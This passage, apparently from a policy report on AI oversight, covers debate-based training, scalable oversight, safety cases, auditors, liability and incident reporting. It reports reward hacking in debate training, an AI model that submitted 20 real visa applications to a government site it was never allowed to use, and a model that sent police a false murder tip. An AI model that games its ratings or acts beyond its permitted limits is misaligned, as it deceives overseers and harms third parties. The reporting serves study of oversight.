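Google DeepMind has tried using debate during training. A model that learns from an AI judge's ratings can learn to get high ratings without being right, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Without a critic, the judge's ratings became steadily less reliable and the model's accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the ratings reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate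 closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques, because critics otherwise learned to win almost every time, even against correct solutions.

### Obfuscated arguments

Even a careful judge can have trouble with a long, complicated argument. In 2020, after experiments in which people played the debaters, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one side breaks a false claim into many smaller ones. Only one of the smaller claims is wrong, and neither side can tell which.

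Factoring shows how this can happen. A fast test can show, without finding any factors, that a very large number isn't prime. Suppose a debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to find one. If only one range contains a factor, an opponent who guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of naming it. The judge can't take the opponent's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

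*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different rules, in which the opponent estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The first debater must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. A debater who can't tell which smaller claim is false can't do this reliably, so hiding the error gives much less of an advantage.

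This works only when small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer much. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 independent steps to hold, lowering the estimate for each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that the whole argument holds from 100% to 37%. An average over 1,000 patients is much safer, because if each estimate is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the average is off by at most that much.

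*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the same limit and introduces newer rules with guarantees that hold in the worst case. The guarantees are mathematical results about idealised debaters. They make debate more promising, but an official still couldn't be sure that a losing argument was false rather than just hard to defend.

### What happens as the capability gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, with one side acting as overseer, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

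| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden culprits | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight is even less likely to succeed when the system being overseen is stronger. Debate's apparently much higher success rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for the other games, because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

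The estimates account for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every extra step adds another chance of failure. If each of five checks worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gives the best chance of success, but even with that number, the success rates are far too low for a system that could do serious harm. Nobody has measured where a human regulator would rank in these games.

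### Officials who use AI to understand AI

An official with a week to read a 300-page safety report could ask an AI assistant to explain the technical terms, find passages that contradict each other and draft questions for the company. A second assistant could then criticise the first one's work, an arrangement that helped in three of Elasky's five pairings.

Relying on an assistant is safest when the official can check the result. Anyone can open a report to confirm that page 212 gives a different number of tests from page 40. If the official asks whether the model is safe, there is nothing similar to look up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judges with a single adviser. An assistant could also show how confident it is, perhaps with colour-coded signals like those that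 researchers in Lahore are testing with physicians, but a confident assistant can still be wrong.

Asking several assistants helps less than it seems, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which an AI judge had been confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three other AI models was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be errors in the answer key, since four systems disagreed with it. But panels of AI judges also did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of the seven sets of questions. Mixing models from different companies may help a little. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels made up of copies of one model became slightly less accurate.

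Officials may also end up relying on a product of the company they supervise, as congressional offices already do. The company might be able to see what a regulator asks and learn what the regulator suspects. It could change or withdraw the model during an investigation. The model might also criticise its maker less harshly than other companies, even if nobody intended that. An official could test for this by swapping two companies' names in a document and comparing the model's criticisms of the two versions, although the model might still recognise the text.

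An agency can avoid some of these problems by running a model with public weights on its own computers. The agency's questions then stay private, and the model changes only when the agency decides to change it. But that model may be weaker than the one under investigation and may still make the same errors.

Using the maker's product is much less risky when an independent check decides the result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, tested the Riemann proof with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped write the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two independently written checkers accepted the full proof, and that anyone with a large enough computer could run them again. But when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory,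 and he could compile the code only after the company gave him temporary access to a bigger one.

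## How can institutions oversee AI without relying on fluent officials?

Officials have long regulated oil rigs, aircraft and medicines that they could not have designed or tested. They get the technical knowledge from others and make a narrower decision themselves. The same approach could work for AI, but most versions of it have failed at least once in another industry.

### Safety cases

In July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, the British government began to require a safety case for every offshore platform. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator has to persuade the regulator before starting work, so an inspector can now stop an unsafe platform without having to find the flaw.

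*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make for a system's safety. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards may be strong enough to stop it, it may be trustworthy even though it could do harm, or AI advisers that have earned trust may vouch for it. Inability is the easiest to test, and METR relied on it heavily when reviewing Anthropic's models.

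The maker of the invented triage tool might argue that its training data represent the hospital's patients, that the tool's five measurements contain the information it needs, and that staff will correct any remaining errors. An independent expert, paid to attack the argument, could ask emergency physicians which patients look well on those measurements when they aren't. The physicians would soon mention patients on beta-blockers. The official could then insist that the maker address this problem without knowing any pharmacology, but would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

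The arrangement fails when nobody seriously challenges the argument. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and the company acting as independent adviser had approved work it hadn't properly checked. Officials should therefore be suspicious of a long safety case that comes with no serious objections.

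### Licensed private verifiers

Few governments have the staff to challenge a leading AI company's safety case. They could license private firms to do it, as financial regulators do with accountants. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that funding government testers would not be enough "because the tests don't exist yet", and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to invent them. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes this idea, argued similarly for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

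Private AI assessors would have few customers to compete for, though. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five leading AI developers in the United States and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. But it warns that a rule requiring approval before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with releases.

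For now, outside audits of the leading US models are mostly voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

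Congress is considering three bills that would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law. The bills need very different expertise from the government:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What government staff must be able to do | What the senior official decides |
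|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Tell a competent verifier from a poor one | Whether to halt a model that seems an imminent danger |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Interpret the findings on every advanced model | Whether to approve each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Test the newest models and write safety standards | Whether to block a release |

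In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff calls himself "far from an expert" on AI and says he wants truly independent monitors inside the companies. His bill, the MONITOR Act, would still require officials to decide on every release, so they would need enough expertise to notice a weak report.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act requires the most expertise. The government would have to recruit evaluators as good as METR's on public salaries. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would give the government time to hire. But if the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every six months, it would be eight times as long by then. The Commerce Secretary could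 issue emergency orders almost immediately, before most of the evaluators had started work. The bill is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would require the least expertise inside government, but it would still leave a hard decision to an official. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of the bill, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. The suspension order would lapse after 45 days, or 90 if the Secretary made a formal written finding. If the developer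 asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

This reverses the burden of proof in a safety case. It protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to win a technical argument within weeks against the people who built the model. The July version also required verifiers to judge whether a developer had done enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Experts can help estimate both, but how much risk the public should bear is a political question that a private firm has no particular authority to answer.

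### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows about delegation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has delegated technical work for decades. Around 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees to do everything itself.

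The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

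Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but it found no evidence that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

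The people with the relevant knowledge worked for Boeing, so a more fluent FAA chief would not have helped much without being told about the change to MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, so lack of expertise doesn't explain the agency's response either. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. An official can see that 15 fatal crashes are too many without an engineering degree, but needs to have decided beforehand what number is too high.

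Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and assign its own advisers to them, and it can fine managers who interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of certain critical new features. In 2024 an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furloughs.

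Private AI verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, because they wouldn't be employees of the developer. But under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would hire its own verifier. The rule on new features would also be hard to apply to AI. Most of a new aircraft resembles older ones, so the FAA can review the few unfamiliar parts itself. A new AI model may have unfamiliar abilities in any area, so a regulator that reviewed everything new itself could delegate little.

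### Who checks the checkers?

Europe already relies on private inspectors for many products. When the AI Act requires an outside assessment of a high-risk system, a national authority designates the body that carries it out. Marcelin notes that this body must be independent of both the provider and the operator. Medical devices have long had a similar system. One of the inspection companies, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality controls of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with cheap, unapproved silicone. TÜV Rheinland was formally independent, but PIP knew when its inspectors were coming. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the inspectors had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants.

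An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how to get more honest audits. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

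An official could run such a scheme without knowing any chemistry, because it needs only a lottery, a fund and someone to repeat a few measurements. The lottery is the weak point for AI, because there are few auditors to draw from. The Washington Examiner article names only three small groups, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as doing the strongest independent work. A developer would soon know all its possible auditors, and a regulator would hesitate to withdraw an auditor's licence if that left only two. Repeating a measurement is also harder when experts disagree on how to measure.

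The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. By contrast, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, may let AI companies set up their own organisation for safety standards. Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but its members would benefit from choosing standards they already met.

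A regulator could also test verifiers before licensing them by giving each one a model with a known hidden flaw, as Anthropic did with its four teams of auditors. The official would only need to know what the flaw was. This would at least expose verifiers who can't find the kinds of flaw that researchers already know how to create.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, would apply a similar test to human oversight in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and shift blame from the agencies that chose the algorithms to the people who operate them. Gaube and colleagues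 cite Green's paper when they acknowledge that some oversight may not be humanly possible.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. One objection is that this could delay useful tools, since hardly anyone has such evidence. But Green's rule doesn't require a human reviewer for every system. The agency can instead present evidence that a tool is accurate enough without one, as the makers of the automated test for diabetic eye damage did.

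Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that it was a test. If not, the software records a miss. A hospital could test the staff who review an AI tool's output the same way, by planting errors in it, as long as it revealed each error before anyone treated the patient.

Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 70%, but chance makes that figure uncertain. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range for a measured rate *p* from *n* errors:

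(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 56% to 81%. A colleague who caught 41 of the 50 errors might be no better. Fifty errors are therefore enough to identify a very poor reviewer, but not to rank the reviewers in a department. If the reviewer caught 140 of 200, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

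The result also gives officials a rough estimate of how many real errors got through, which they can use without understanding the AI system. If the same reviewer found 14 real errors, and these were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the total was probably about 14 / 0.70 = 20, so about six would still be in the files.

People can only plant errors they think of. Nobody would have included a patient on beta-blockers in the test before the triage tool's problem with them was known. Frequent tests can also make reviewers seem more vigilant than they normally are, as in the medical experiments. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated luggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The test must also include correct outputs, to identify reviewers who flag everything.

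A good score on images may not mean the whole system works. ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts in 2015. A hospital should therefore check whether a flagged score changes where the patient goes.

### Liability and insurance

Regulators usually have to foresee a danger, but courts can wait until someone is hurt. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer, which knows the system best, a reason to find problems first. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a claimant must show that the developer was careless, so the court has to work out what a careful developer would have done. Strict liability removes that question, because the claimant must show only that the system caused the harm and, under some versions, that it was defective.

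The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but experts say US law may not cover AI agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

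Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push AI companies to enter their customers' lines of business. Both effects are plausible, because a developer can't control what people do with a model once it has published the weights, and a developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to offer the customer's service itself.

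A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can expect to lose only

$500 billion × 1/1,000 = $500 million

Purely for financial reasons, it would spend at most a tenth of what is justified to remove the risk. In a large enough disaster, there may also be no working court to sue in.

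Insurance could help, because an insurer can demand precautions before any harm occurs. In 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting the boilers it insured. American boilers exploded often enough at the time for the company to learn why. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the insurance data firm Verisk to exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. Even compulsory insurance may cover only a fraction of the damage. American nuclear operators must belong to a scheme that would pay about $16 billion after an accident, while the Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at roughly ten times that.

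Liability also fails when victims don't know what hurt them. If the triage tool underestimated how urgently a patient needed care, the family might never learn that the hospital had used it. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which reviewed records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. If one family in fifty sued over the tool's mistake, the manufacturer would pay for only a small part of the harm.

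### Incident reports

During a test in 2026, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported this and other incidents to the government in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that new federal guidance calls such an event a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The term excludes cases where an attacker tricked the model into acting. The guidance also covers near misses.

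Officials can learn a lot from such reports without being able to test a model. The developer has to know what its systems did, and the official has to notice when similar events recur and decide whether to demand a fix. Safety officers in hospitals and airlines already do this. For the triage tool, five reports of patients with normal pulses who later collapsed might lead someone to compare the patients' drug lists.

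Incident reporting fails when companies don't notice what has happened. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A strict reporting deadline starting at detection would have saved a few days at most, because nearly all the delay came before that. Anthropic would have needed better monitoring to alert the police much sooner.

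Companies may also prefer to stay silent. The White House declared in October that reporting was "not optional", but Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) note that it didn't say what would happen to a company that failed to report. Hoefer points out that the most useful reports, which explain what failed and when engineers knew, are also the most useful to someone suing the company. Liability can therefore discourage reporting. In November the White House task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*).

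American aviation has a narrower solution. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Removing names would protect AI companies less, because there are so few leading developers that the details of an incident often reveal which one was involved. But the law could still protect the report itself, so that a victim could sue over the false murder tip but couldn't use the company's own analysis as evidence.

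### Limits fixed in advance

A police officer can enforce a drink-driving limit without knowing how alcohol affects the brain. Scientists and legislators chose the limit beforehand, and the officer only compares a reading with it. AI regulators could work the same way if a company had to stop, or add safeguards, whenever a test result passed a fixed limit. Setting the limit early also makes it harder to argue for an exception once money depends on the decision. The FAA had no rule for what to do with its estimate of 15 crashes.

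Fixed limits require reliable measurements, which AI regulators don't yet have. Suppose a law required a pause when a model could handle 24-hour tasks. METR's range of estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that nobody could have told whether the model had passed that limit. With measurements this uncertain, the official needs expertise or has to decide whether uncertainty counts for or against the company. A rule could require the company to show that even the top of the range is below the limit, which would give it a reason to pay for better tests.

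Computing power is easier to measure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let officials raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Companies can also set their own limits. The six that signed the White House agreement have promised to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 for controls meant to stop models accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Officials could easily check whether these standards exist, but meeting them may not mean much because the companies write them.

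### Citizens' assemblies

Experts can estimate a risk, but they have no special right to decide how much of it other people should accept. A citizens' assembly is one way to make that decision more representative. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they roughly match the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members hear experts who disagree, discuss the evidence for several days and make recommendations. They need no prior knowledge of AI, and officials decide whether to follow their advice. Ireland's assembly recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and voters approved the change by about two to one a year later.

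*Trading off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two citizens' juries held in England in 2019. The 36 jurors, in Manchester and Coventry, heard from specialists over five days, then compared an AI system that could explain its decisions with a more accurate one that couldn't. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations as much weight or more for hiring and criminal justice. Their answers depended on what was at stake for the person affected, which people can judge without knowing how the system works.

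An assembly could decide how cautious the triage tool should be, a question its engineers can't settle. A more cautious tool would underestimate fewer patients' needs but send more healthy people to the front of the queue. Members could judge, for example, whether avoiding one dangerous delay is worth making 30 other people wait an extra hour. Their decision would give the regulator a limit to enforce and the manufacturer a target for its safety case.

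An assembly's conclusions depend heavily on who chooses the witnesses and writes the question. An assembly that hears only from AI companies, or only from their critics, will probably reach a predictable answer. Members may find it much harder to weigh a tiny chance of catastrophe than an hour's wait, especially when experts' estimates differ a hundredfold. One country's assembly also can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere who would share the risk.

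Governments can also ignore what a citizens' assembly proposes. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron of France promised that the proposals of a citizens' climate convention would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. The 150 members made 149 proposals, and the government later weakened or dropped many of them. In 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.
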